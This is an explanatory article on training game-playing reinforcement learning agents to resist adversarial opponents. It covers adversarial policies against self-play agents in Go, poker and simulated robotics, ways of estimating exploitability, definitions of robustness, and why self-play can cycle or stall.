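# Training game-playing agents to resist adversarial opponents

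## Competitive games, adversarial opponents and what robustness means

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more reward. In competitive games, this method has produced programs that defeat world champions at Go and the video game Dota 2, largely by having the agent play against copies of itself. Such programs are strong against ordinary opponents, but many lose to an opponent trained solely to beat them. Researchers call this opponent an adversarial policy, or adversary, and the agent it attacks the victim. They have tried to make victims more robust by training them further against the adversaries that beat them, training them against populations of opponents, using methods that aim at a game-theoretic equilibrium, and adding detectors that switch the agent to more cautious play when its opponent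 looks suspicious.

An early demonstration used a game called *You Shall Not Pass*, in which two simulated humanoid robots face each other. The runner wins by crossing a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner fails. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took a runner that had learned through self-play and trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground and wins 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for a normal blocker. Lying down is not enough by itself, since a lifeless blocker that exerted no control won less than 1% of the time. Training the new blocker took 20 million steps, less than 3% of the number used to train the runner.

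### Games, policies and rewards

A policy gives the probability that an agent will take each available action in each situation it can face. Most of the games here are two-player Markov games, which have a set of states and, for each player, a set of actions. At every step both players act, the current state and the two actions determine the probabilities of the next state, and each player receives a reward. Each player tries to maximise its expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less. In poker and other games with hidden information, a player sees only part of the state, so its policy depends on what it has observed. Lloyd Shapley introduced Markov games and, as *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* recounts, proved that the two-player zero-sum kind always has an equilibrium.

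A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Littman brought this case into reinforcement learning in 1994, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, and noted that a single reward function then serves for both players, one maximising it and the other minimising it. An adversary tries to minimise the victim's reward, which in a zero-sum game is the same as playing to win. In other games the two goals can differ. A driver who rams another car lowers both drivers' rewards, and no driving policy, however good, is safe from him. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) uses the term self-sabotage for such behaviour, in which the training objective makes an agent act against its own interest in the underlying game.

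Self-play is the usual way to train for a zero-sum game. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the common routine, in which one agent's policy stays frozen while the other adapts to it, and then the roles swap. Many versions also use older copies of the agents as opponents. The humanoid runner, for example, had trained against randomly chosen past versions of its opponent.

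### Freezing the victim

Suppose the victim stops learning and its policy ν stays fixed. From the attacker's side there is then no second player left, only an environment that happens to contain one. If the attacker takes action *a* in state *s*, the chance of reaching state *s′* is the sum, over every action *b* the victim might take, of

ν(b given s) × T(s′ given s, a, b),

where T holds the transition probabilities of the original game. The victim's habits have become part of the physics. What remains is a Markov decision process, the standard single-agent problem that reinforcement learning exists to solve, and the attacker can apply an off-the-shelf algorithm with winning as the reward. The attacker needs no theory of why the victim is weak.

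The optimal solution to this single-agent problem is a best response, the policy that scores highest against the fixed opponent. Training an adversary is an attempt to find one. Reinforcement learning rarely finds the optimum on a large problem, so a trained adversary generally does less damage than a true best response would.

### Equilibrium and exploitability

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies, one for each player, that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by deviating alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, all equilibria give the first player the same expected payoff, called the value of the game and written V here.

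Write u(π, σ) for the expected payoff to a player using policy π against an opponent using σ. If π and σ are in equilibrium then u(π, σ) = V, and the opponent cannot push this figure lower by switching to anything else. So an equilibrium policy earns at least V against every opponent, including one trained specifically to beat it. For any other policy the shortfall measures the weakness. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define it as

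exploitability(π) = V − u(π, b(π)),

where b(π) is the opponent's best response to π. (They then average the figure over the two players, since in many games the roles differ.)

Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the calculation. A win scores 1, a loss scores −1 and a draw scores 0, and the value of the game is 0. We can compare uniform play, which chooses each move with probability 1/3, with a policy that plays rock with probability 0.5, paper with probability 0.3 and scissors with probability 0.2.

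| Opponent always plays | Payoff to the 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.2 policy | Payoff to uniform play |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.3 − 0.2 = +0.1 | 0 |
| Paper | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2 | 0 |

An opponent that mixes its moves produces a weighted average of these rows, so no mixture gives the skewed policy a lower average payoff than always playing paper does. The skewed policy's exploitability is therefore 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3 per game. Uniform play has zero exploitability, but its average payoff is also zero against every opponent.

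Ordinary matches can hide the difference. The skewed policy breaks even against uniform play and beats opponents that play scissors too often. On average, it loses to constant paper and beats constant scissors, yet constant scissors beats constant paper every time. This kind of cycle is called non-transitivity, and where it occurs, no ranking by strength can predict who beats whom.

Robustness here means worst-case performance. Littman described the game-theoretic convention as judging each policy against the opponent that makes it look worst. A perfectly robust policy has zero exploitability. No Go program achieves this, since optimal play is far out of computational reach. Nobody can calculate a Go program's exploitability exactly, because that requires a pass through the whole game tree, but a trained adversary provides a lower bound on it. For large games, the practical questions are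 therefore how hard the remaining weaknesses are to find and how much they hurt the victim's results once someone has found them.

### What the attacker may do

Any claim of robustness depends on how much access the attacker has to the victim. A white-box attacker can read the victim's network weights and activations and compute gradients through the network. A grey-box attacker can run the victim's policy on any input but cannot inspect its weights or activations. A black-box attacker observes only the victim's actions in play. Gleave and colleagues assumed black-box access, with no limit on the number of observations. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, assumed grey-box access to KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, and used its network to predict its replies while searching for moves. They also tested the resulting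 adversaries on programs the adversaries had never trained against, which amounts to an extreme black-box attack. The labels are not quite standard, since Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, use "grey-box" for an attacker who can train against the fixed victim without inspecting its weights, which is close to what Gleave and colleagues called black-box in the humanoid experiments.

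All of these studies freeze the victim. This assumption favours the attacker, because a victim that kept learning would change the environment in which the adversary trained and might unlearn the weakness before anyone could exploit it. Gleave and colleagues argue that the assumption is still realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it so that retraining does not introduce new faults.

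Much of the earlier work on attacking reinforcement learning let the attacker alter the victim's observations directly, for instance by adding faint noise to the image on a screen. An adversarial policy can change what the victim sees only by making legal moves in the shared game, just as a pedestrian can step in front of a self-driving car's camera but cannot edit its images. Wang and colleagues make this distinction in criticizing an attack on KataGo by Lan and colleagues, which added two adversarially chosen moves to the board. They observe that someone able to force moves on an opponent could simply make it resign.

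They also set a condition on what counts as an exploit. A stronger Go player would beat KataGo without revealing any particular flaw in it, so they look for non-transitivity: the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some baseline player, and the baseline beats the adversary. Their adversaries easily meet this condition, defeating KataGo at superhuman settings but losing to human amateurs. They also track how much computation the adversary used, to rule out attacks that work only by using more computation than the victim.

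### Why self-play might be expected to suffice

Wang and colleagues and Czempin and Gleave both acknowledge a reasonable argument that adversarial attacks on self-play agents should fail. Self-play is already a form of adversarial training, because the agent always trains against an opponent that is trying to win. If the agent has a weakness that is easy to find, it will lose games until it learns to correct it. Idealised versions of self-play converge to a Nash equilibrium, where the agent's policy cannot be exploited. An agent trained with enough self-play should therefore have few weaknesses for an adversary to find.

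The claim about equilibrium policies is sound, for the reason given above. The claim about training against an opponent is true but weaker than it looks, because the opponent is a copy of the agent or closely resembles it. The opponent explores the strategies its own training led it to, and the agent can become very good at countering those while learning little about others.

The main question is whether training converges. The classic result concerns fictitious play, a procedure George Brown proposed in 1949, in which each player repeatedly chooses a best response to the opponent's average play so far. Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this process converges to the value of the game in any finite two-player zero-sum game. The zero-sum condition is essential. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes a three-by-three variation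 on rock-paper-scissors, discovered by Shapley in 1964, that is not zero-sum and in which fictitious play never reaches an equilibrium. Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver (2015), in *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games*, extended the method to games with many moves and replaced the exact calculations with machine learning. Their version relies on conditions that a large neural network may well fail to meet.

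**Best responses.** The learned responses may be imperfect, but their shortfall has to shrink to zero as training goes on. Heinrich and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. If a response is within ε of optimal against the current average, and the average then moves by a step of size α towards the new responses, the old response is still within ε + α(R − ε) of optimal, where R is the range of possible payoffs. With payoffs between −1 and 1, ε = 0.1 and α = 0.01, the shortfall grows to at most 0.119, so each round of learning has only a small gap to make up, though it has to do so every time. Czempin and Gleave point out that deep reinforcement learning can instead get stuck in a local optimum or a cycle.

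The average of all the policies a player has used converges to equilibrium, but the latest policy may not. In rock-paper-scissors, the latest best response is typically a single fixed move, with exploitability 1, even when the average policy plays each move about a third of the time. Many self-play systems nevertheless deploy the latest network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) tested how much averaging matters in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards. The agent trained a second network to imitate its own past responses, sampled uniformly at random from its whole history. Training diverged when the samples came from a sliding window of recent play instead.

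To learn a best response, an agent has to explore enough of the game. Self-play covers the positions that its two players tend to reach, so a runner whose opponents all stand up and block gets little practice against one that writhes on the floor.

**Capacity.** The learner must also be able to represent the policy. In Heinrich and Silver's poker experiments, larger networks came closer to equilibrium. Littman's 1994 paper gives a starker example, using agents trained to play simplified soccer on a four-by-five grid. One agent used ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and picks the highest, and trained against another learner of the same design. It won 99.5% of its games against a random opponent and 76.3% against a hand-written one. Another agent, trained with minimax-Q, a variant that assumes the worst about the opponent and can randomise its moves, won only 53.7%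 against the hand-written player. Littman then froze each agent and trained a challenger against it, in what may be one of the earliest frozen-victim tests in the field. The minimax-Q agent won 37.5% of games against its challenger, while the Q-learning agent won none because it could learn only deterministic play, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence.

Even when all the conditions hold, convergence can take impractically long. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error in fictitious play falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. Yuanhao Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten actions a side in which the error falls only as one over the cube root of the number of rounds, however ties are broken. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial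 Convergence of Fictitious Play*, then constructed a game for every whole number k from 2 upwards in which the error falls as one over the k-th root, so no fixed root gives a guarantee for all games. At k = 10, the game has 116 actions a side, and halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds. These games were built for the purpose, and they don't establish how fast fictitious play would converge on Go or poker.

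Recent experiments give little sign that trained agents reach equilibrium play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a test on the fighting game Street Fighter, in which a standard learning algorithm trained a new exploiter against each of several frozen agents. Agents from two-player training, including two methods that use populations of opponents, were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained in the single-player game. Each exploiter still learned to beat its agent more than half the time, which rules out exact equilibrium play. The further the exploiter's win rate was above half, the further the agent was from equilibrium, though this measure would understate the distance if the exploiter stopped improving early.

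## Measuring exploitability when the worst opponent cannot be computed

A few thousand games are enough to estimate a win rate, which is an average, but exploitability depends on the maximum score any opponent could achieve, and the opponent who achieves it may never appear in a sample of games. Calculating exploitability exactly requires working backwards from finished games, whose scores are known. When the victim is to move, a position's value is the average value of the positions that can follow, weighted by how often the victim plays each move. When the attacker is to move, the position is worth as much as the attacker's best move. Finding that move requires valuing all the others too, since any of them could lead to a line of play that beats the victim, so in the worst case the calculation has to traverse the whole game tree.

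Hidden information makes the worst opponent harder to compute. A poker player cannot distinguish situations that differ only in the opponent's cards, so they have to choose one action for all of them. Such a group is called an information state. The attacker's best action there depends on how likely the victim is to hold each possible hand, which depends on how the victim would have played each hand up to that point.

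Whether exploitability can be calculated exactly depends on the size of the game. *StratFormer* (2026) uses a game with 936 information states, small enough to store an equilibrium as a lookup table. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, released code for five larger games, including Liar's Dice and versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which the players cannot see each other's moves. These games have between 6 and 27 million information states, and one calculation takes roughly 30 to 90 seconds. Exploitability has also been calculated exactly in two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points. Timbers and colleagues put the no-limit version, where players can bet any number of their chips, at about 10¹⁶⁰ and Go at about 10¹⁷⁰, and consider both intractable.

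For games of that size, researchers build an attacker and see how well it does. Whatever policy σ the attacker uses, the victim scores at least as much against it as against a best response, so

V − u(π, σ) ≤ exploitability(π).

An attacker's average payoff is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. A failed attack therefore doesn't show that the victim is robust, because a better attacker might have succeeded. For example, an attacker who tries only constant rock and constant scissors against the skewed rock-paper-scissors policy above loses on average with both, and gets lower bounds of −0.1 and −0.2. The policy's exploitability is 0.3, which an attacker finds only by trying constant paper.

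### Local best response in poker

Poker researchers have relied on local best response, an attacker that needs little computation. *Eqilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2017) introduced it to test programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition. Until then, researchers had judged no-limit programs by playing them against each other.

The attacker must be able to look up how the victim would act with any hand. It starts by treating every hand the victim could hold as equally likely. Each time the victim acts, the attacker multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the victim would have acted that way with it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is exact because the attacker knows the victim's strategy.

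To choose its own action, the attacker assumes that both players will simply check or call from then on. Folding scores 0. If *w* is its chance of winning when the players show their cards, calling scores

*w* × pot − (1 − *w*) × cost of calling.

For a bet of size *a*, the attacker also works out the chance *f* that the victim folds, and recalculates *w* against only the hands with which the victim would stay in. The bet scores

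*f* × pot + (1 − *f*) × [*w* × (pot + *a*) − (1 − *w*) × (cost of calling + *a*)].

Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, there is nothing to call, and the attacker has a 55% chance of winning. Checking scores 55. Suppose also that the victim would fold to a bet of 100 chips 40% of the time, and that the attacker would win 45% of the time against the remaining hands. Betting then scores 40 + 0.6 × (90 − 55) = 61, so the attacker bets.

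This method plans only one action ahead and makes a crude guess about the rest of the hand. It is still a legal way to play poker, so its average winnings are a lower bound on its opponent's exploitability, apart from sampling error. The table gives these winnings in thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two forced bets) per hand. A player who folds every hand loses 750. Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition, and the two Hyperborean programs came from the University of Alberta.

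| Program | Attacker may only fold or call | Attacker may also bet the pot or all its chips, in the last two rounds | Attacker chooses among 56 bet sizes, in all rounds | Attacker chooses among 56 bet sizes, in the last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2013 | 1,048 | 4,040 | 619 | 5,062 |
| Hyperborean 2014 | 721 | 3,852 | 574 | 4,675 |
| Slumbot 2016 | 522 | 4,020 | 763 | 3,763 |
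| Act1 2016 | 407 | 2,597 | 2,429 | 3,302 |

Every program lost more than four times as much to its most successful attacker as it would have lost by folding every hand. No match among the top three programs in 2016 had a margin above 24. Lisý and Bowling attribute most of the weakness to the programs treating similar hands as identical to simplify the game, since the attacker's gains came mostly from ordinary bet sizes that the programs had planned for.

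The results also depend heavily on the attacker's setup. With 56 bet sizes available in every round, it won 619 from Hyperborean 2013. When it could bet only in the last two rounds, it won 5,062, because it no longer made large bets before learning much about the victim's cards.

A failed attack can make a program look much harder to exploit than it is. A fifth program distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. When local best response was restricted to those bet sizes, it lost 536 to the program, although a full best response under the same restriction would have won 90. With 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, local best response won 2,403.

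### Learning a best response

Local best response needs a hand-written rule for valuing the rest of the game, and good rules are hard to find outside poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced the rule with a neural network and the single step of planning with a deeper search. They call the method ISMCTS-BR. It works as follows:

1. The attacker samples the hidden part of the game, such as the victim's cards, from the exact probabilities implied by the victim's policy and the play so far.
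2. It plays out a possible continuation. Its own moves follow a rule that favours moves that have scored well or that the search has rarely tried, and the victim's moves come from the victim's policy.
3. When the continuation reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates the attacker's final score from there. The search uses this estimate to update its record of the moves that led to the position.
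4. After many such simulations, the attacker chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.
5. The network then learns from the games played. It adjusts its score estimates towards the actual results and its move suggestions towards the choices the search made, so that later searches start from better guesses.

The first four steps are search and the fifth is reinforcement learning. The attacker needs only grey-box access. If querying the victim is slow, the attacker can search using an imitation of the victim instead. This may weaken the attack, but the lower bound remains valid as long as the final games are against the real victim.

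Timbers and colleagues first tested the method where they could calculate exploitability exactly. In seven small games, they attacked policies that were still exploitable because the equilibrium-finding algorithm had run for only ten iterations. The attacker found between 94.9% and 99.9% of the exact exploitability. In limit hold'em, against a player that acted at random, the attacker won 7,960 thousandths of a big blind per hand, summed over the two playing positions, compared with 5,690 for local best response and 8,800 for an exact best response. Against a player that always called, local best response won slightly more than the attacker because its assumption about future play happened to be correct.

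Despite its success in these tests, ISMCTS-BR was not always the strongest attacker. It won 1,259 against a reconstruction of Slumbot, whereas local best response, betting only in the later rounds, had won 4,020 against the original. ISMCTS-BR needed less knowledge of poker, but the larger bound is a better measure of how weak Slumbot was.

They then attacked two Go agents modelled on AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns by self-play and chooses moves by tree search. One agent learned to predict final results, as AlphaZero does, and the other learned from its own predictions 25 steps later. The second agent was stronger, and the first won only 23.25% of the games between them. Yet the attacker won about 40% of games against the stronger agent and only about 20% against the weaker one.

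These figures suggest that the weaker player was also less exploitable, but both are lower bounds, so they cannot establish that ranking. The attacker's training schedule mattered more than the difference between the agents. Timbers and colleagues trained a new attacker against a victim that ran only one simulation per move, then raised the victim's search in stages to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 simulations. The attacker's win rate rose to around 90%, which showed that the first attack had greatly underestimated how exploitable these agents were.

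A learned attacker can also be used in training. *ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2023) trains a strategy to minimise its estimated exploitability while a second network learns to maximise it. The second network takes the current strategy as input and outputs a response, so it does not have to relearn its answer whenever the strategy changes. The paper's other method keeps several candidate responses and trains the strategy against whichever does best. Both methods outperformed earlier ones on a range of games with continuous actions. However, the estimate is still only a lower bound on exploitability. A strategy can reduce it by shifting to weaknesses that the learned attacker misses, so the final test needs an attacker that played no part in the training.

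### Why ratings miss the problem

The Elo system used in chess and Go gives each player a single number. If a player is rated *d* points higher than its opponent, its predicted score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. The 23.25% result between the two Go agents corresponds to a gap of 207 points. A single number per player cannot represent non-transitivity. Three players who always choose rock, paper and scissors respectively would get equal ratings, although every match between them is one-sided and all three are as exploitable as the game allows.

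A win rate against a fixed pool of opponents can also hide a serious weakness. An agent that always beats 99 opponents and always loses to the hundredth averages 99%, but an attacker who copies the hundredth can win every game. If the pool doesn't contain that opponent, the average is 100%. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) warns that playing against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents, which learn to exploit those opponents' peculiarities but remain vulnerable themselves. Its evaluation uses exact best responses instead.

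Direct matches are still informative about ordinary play, and their results sometimes agree with exploitability. In the five games that Rudolph and colleagues studied, the less exploitable agents also tended to win direct matches. In large games, few other measures are often available. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports exact exploitability for medium-sized games but describes head-to-head performance as the standard measure for large ones.

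Recent work therefore uses games that are complicated enough to be interesting but small enough for exploitability to be measured exactly. Rudolph and colleagues argue that the traditional test games are too small, since an agent can succeed by learning precise probabilities for a few recurring situations. In a large game, it has to play well in situations it has never seen. Across 7,000 training runs on their new benchmark, several specialised game-theoretic methods failed to outperform simpler, general-purpose ones that researchers had often dismissed. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) argues that these games require little exploration, and adds longer ones in which rewards are harder to find. Such benchmarks can show which training methods tend to produce robust agents, but not whether a particular Go program is robust.

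Even exact exploitability figures are not always comparable, because definitions vary. Martin and Sandholm add up what each player could gain by switching to a best response, while *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) averages those gains. For the same pair of policies, the sum is twice the average.

### Three definitions of robustness

Exploitability measures how much damage the worst opponent can do, but not how hard that opponent is to find. Timbers and colleagues compared two policies in Leduc poker, one that always folds and one from a few iterations of an equilibrium-finding algorithm. The policies' exact exploitabilities were 1 and 1.01, but the second was much harder for the attacker to learn to exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) proposes three definitions that account for the difficulty of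 the attack and the kind of mistake it causes.

The first is human robustness. An agent is human-robust if there is no moment in a game at which a person of ordinary skill, taking over without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally do substantially better. KataGo fails this test even after training against known attacks. In one kind of attack, it lets its opponent capture a large ring of its stones, which an amateur would save by capturing the weak group inside the ring. Losing to a much stronger Go program would not count as a failure, because an amateur who took over would also lose.

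Training-compute robustness measures the cost of an attack. Let *T* be the set of training methods open to the attacker, and let π be the victim's policy. The robustness of π at level *p* is

R_p(π) is the smallest compute(τ) among all methods τ in *T* whose adversary beats π in at least a fraction 1 − *p* of games.

The adversary may use no more computation per move than the victim does. Nobody can try every training method, so each successful attack gives only an upper bound on the minimum training an adversary needs. For example, the humanoid blocker won 86% of its games after training for less than 3% as many steps as its victim, so the victim's robustness at the 14% level is below 3%.

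In a symmetric game, the compute used to train a victim is a trivial upper bound on the compute needed to beat it half the time. An attacker can repeat the victim's training to get an equally good player, which should win half its games against the original. If the attacker can read the victim's weights, it can copy them and needs no training at all.

Inference-compute robustness is how quickly the victim's win rate improves as it gets more computation per move. Tseng and colleagues compare this with how quickly the victim improves against a copy of itself that has a fixed budget. An undefended KataGo network lost 97% of games to one adversary at 4,096 visits and still lost 72% at 10 million, so the extra computation helped very little. A later, hardened network lost 81% of games to a different adversary at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. It was robust in this sense against that adversary,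 but not in the other two senses, because the adversary took less than 5% as much computation to train and exploited a mistake that an amateur would avoid. The overall measure uses the slowest improvement against any adversary, and another adversary still won 42% of games against the same network at 65,536 visits.

### What an evaluation should report

A claim that a defence works is hard to assess without the following information:

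- Results against fresh adversaries. Beating the opponents used in training shows only that the victim has learned to handle those opponents.
- Results from several random seeds and starting points. Three of the victims in Tseng and colleagues' experiments appeared fairly robust until a later adversary beat them all, which suggests that the earlier attackers had got stuck. Starting an adversary from a network that had not yet learned the usual attack also led to a different exploit. Rudolph and colleagues chose their settings in one set of runs and then tested them with ten new seeds, which avoids reporting a lucky run as typical.
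- The attacker's training compute, including what it inherited. One adversary cost 3,671 GPU-days in total, about 9% of its victim's training cost. But 3,378 of those days had gone into an older adversary from which it started. For an attacker who already had the older one, the extra cost was 293 GPU-days, or about 0.7%.
- The victim's search budget, preferably over a wide range. A single setting can make the same defence look excellent or useless.
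- The victim's strength against normal opponents. After nine rounds of adversarial training, Tseng and colleagues' final victim lost 66% of games to the network it had started from, with both using 4,096 visits.

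## Small games in which self-play goes in circles

An agent trained to beat a player who always chooses rock will learn to play paper. The next agent learns scissors to beat paper, and the one after that goes back to rock. Each agent wins every game against its predecessor, yet each has an exploitability of 1, the highest possible, so the win rate against the previous version doesn't show whether the agents are becoming harder to exploit.

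Rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case, because no move is better overall than any other. In Go, some players are plainly stronger than others, but there are also cycles. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, showed how to separate the cycles from the differences in strength.

### Splitting a game into strength and cycles

In a symmetric game, both players have the same options. Write φ(v, w) for the expected payoff to agent v against agent w. If the game is also zero-sum, φ(w, v) = −φ(v, w). Now give each agent a rating f(v), which is its average payoff against all the agents under consideration, itself included. Every payoff then splits into two parts:

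φ(v, w) = [f(v) − f(w)] + c(v, w).

The part in brackets is transitive, since it always favors the agent with the higher rating. The remainder, c, is cyclic. For each agent it averages to zero over all opponents, so losses to some opponents cancel any gains against others.

Three agents are enough to show both parts at work:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.7 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
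| B | −0.7 | 0 | +0.7 | 0 |
| C | +0.1 | −0.7 | 0 | −0.2 |

Based on ratings alone, A would beat C by 0.4. The cyclic part subtracts 0.5, so C wins by 0.1 despite having the lowest rating. If the cyclic part were only 0.3, A would beat both others and there would be no cycle. The split between the ratings and the cyclic part also depends on which agents are in the pool. If the pool were almost all copies of C, B would have the highest rating.

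In a purely transitive game, an agent that improves against one opponent improves against all of them, because the opponent's rating only subtracts a constant. Any training opponent will do in principle, but one of similar strength works better. Under the Elo model, the slope of the win probability *p* is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 for an even match and about 0.01 for an agent that wins 99% of its games. The agent therefore gets about a twenty-fifth as much learning signal from such a weak opponent as from an even match. Self-play avoids this by matching the agent with its equal.

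Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play relies on the assumption that an agent that beats the latest version also beats all the earlier ones, which can fail in the cyclic part of a game. Most games have both a cyclic part and a part in which players can be ranked by strength. *A-PSRO* (2023) repeats a comparison of such games to a spinning top, with strength along the axis and cycles around it.

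### The disc game

Balduzzi and colleagues use the disc game to show what self-play does when a game is purely cyclic. Each agent is a point in a disc, here of radius 1. The payoff to v against w is

v · Aw, where Aw = (−w₂, w₁).

The matrix A turns w anticlockwise by a quarter-turn. The payoff equals the length of v times the length of w times the sine of the anticlockwise angle from w to v, so v wins if it is less than half a turn anticlockwise from w. Three equally spaced points on the rim behave like rock, paper and scissors. Each beats one of the others by 0.87 and loses to the third by the same amount.

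Suppose an agent at w trains by gradient ascent against a copy of itself. The payoff to v against w increases fastest in the direction Aw, which is perpendicular to w. The best response to w is the point on the rim in that direction, and it wins |Aw| = |w|. Since a symmetric zero-sum game has a value of 0, the exploitability of w is its distance from the centre. The agent has to move inwards to become harder to exploit, but self-play always pushes it sideways.

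With a step of size η, the new policy is w + ηAw. It beats the old one by η|w|², because w · Aw = 0. By Pythagoras, its length is |w|√(1 + η²), so it is slightly more exploitable than the old one. Starting from (0.5, 0) with η = 0.2, the agent moves to (0.5, 0.1), then to (0.48, 0.2), and continues around the disc.

| Step | Payoff against the previous policy | Payoff against the starting policy | Exploitability |
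|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 0.51 |
| 8 | +0.07 | +0.29 | 0.58 |
| 16 | +0.09 | −0.01 | 0.68 |
| 24 | +0.12 | −0.40 | 0.80 |
| 32 | +0.17 | +0.02 | 0.94 |

By step 24, each new version of the agent has beaten the one before it, by growing margins, yet the latest version loses heavily to the starting policy. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but never reverse it. With infinitesimally small steps, the agent would move in a circle and its exploitability would stay at 0.5.

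The cycle is not visible at first, because the policies from steps 0 to 15 span less than half a turn. Each one beats all the earlier ones, so the game looks transitive. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) proves that a disc game among a given set of players must be either fully transitive or fully cyclic, and adding the policy from the next step changes this set from transitive to cyclic. Balduzzi and colleagues warn that an agent that seems outclassed could always turn out to be part of a cycle that is only partly visible.

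### Three failures that look alike

A strategic cycle is only one reason self-play can fail to reduce exploitability. According to *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), cycling can make agents forget how to play against their earlier selves. Forgetting can also happen without any cycle in the game. Strategic cycles, forgetting and local equilibria can all look the same in a training curve, with the agent staying competitive with its current opponent while new adversaries keep beating it.

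In a strategic cycle, the agent learns the right response to each new opponent, but the structure of the game means that this response loses to some older opponents. In the disc game, no single policy beats a set of opponents spread evenly around the rim.

Forgetting comes from the network, because training against one opponent changes weights that the agent also uses against others. Suppose an agent must dodge right when an attack comes from the left, and left when it comes from the right. Its probability of dodging right is σ(b + cx), where σ is the logistic function, b and c are learned weights, and x is 1 for an attack from the left and 0 for one from the right. Starting from zero, training against a left-sided attacker raises both weights equally. Once both reach 2, the agent dodges correctly 98% of the time. Training against a right-sided attacker then changes only b, because x is 0.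 When b reaches −4, the agent dodges this attacker correctly 98% of the time, but its success rate against the first attacker has dropped to 12%. This drop is avoidable, since b = −4 and c = 8 would give 98% against both. Czempin and Gleave mention a real case in which a humanoid fine-tuned against an adversary got worse against its normal opponent.

In a local equilibrium, every small change makes the policy worse against its current opponent, although a large change would win. Consider a game in which each player writes down two digits. Writing 00 beats 01 and 10, writing 11 beats 00, and all other pairings are draws. A player who writes 11 can never lose. Suppose, though, that an agent writes each digit independently, choosing 1 with probability *x*, and that training begins at *x* = 0. Against an opponent who writes 00, its average payoff is

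*x*² − 2*x*(1 − *x*) = 3*x*² − 2*x*,

which is negative until *x* exceeds 2/3. With *x* = 0.05, the agent will write 11 and win about once in 400 games, but it will lose 38 of them. It therefore learns to stop experimenting and settles on 00, with an exploitability of 1. Self-play may have missed the prone blocker in *You Shall Not Pass* for a similar reason, since lying down paid off only in combination with the right movements.

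### Playing every checkpoint against every other

Developers usually save copies of an agent, called checkpoints, as it trains. Playing every checkpoint against every other gives a table of results that can help identify the failure. If training is progressing steadily, each checkpoint beats all the earlier ones. In the disc game, a checkpoint beats those 1 to 15 steps earlier, loses to those 16 to 31 steps earlier, then beats older ones again. Wins and losses therefore form diagonal stripes across the table.

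Forgetting produces more scattered losses. A late checkpoint may lose to an early one that several checkpoints in between could beat. But wins and losses alone can't identify the cause, because any loss to an older checkpoint may complete a cycle in the results. Researchers can separate the two causes by training a new agent against all the checkpoints at once. If it learns to beat them all, a single policy can beat both the older and newer opponents, so the original agent probably forgot how to beat the older ones.

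When training has stalled in a local equilibrium, the recent checkpoints are nearly identical and score about evenly against one another. The same would happen if training had succeeded, so telling the two cases apart requires both the table of results between checkpoints and an attack by a new adversary.

| Cause | Latest checkpoint against older ones | New agent trained against all checkpoints | Fresh adversary |
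|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic cycle | Wins and losses in regular bands | Cannot beat them all once they span the cycle | Wins |
| Forgetting | Scattered losses | Can beat them all | Wins |
| Local equilibrium | About even with recent ones | Wins only if it explores more widely | Wins only if it explores more widely |
| Equilibrium reached | About even with recent ones | Cannot beat the recent ones | Cannot win |

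These are idealised patterns, and a real training run can have several problems at once. The table also covers only the strategies that training has produced. In an asymmetric game such as *You Shall Not Pass*, it would have runner checkpoints along one side and blocker checkpoints along the other.

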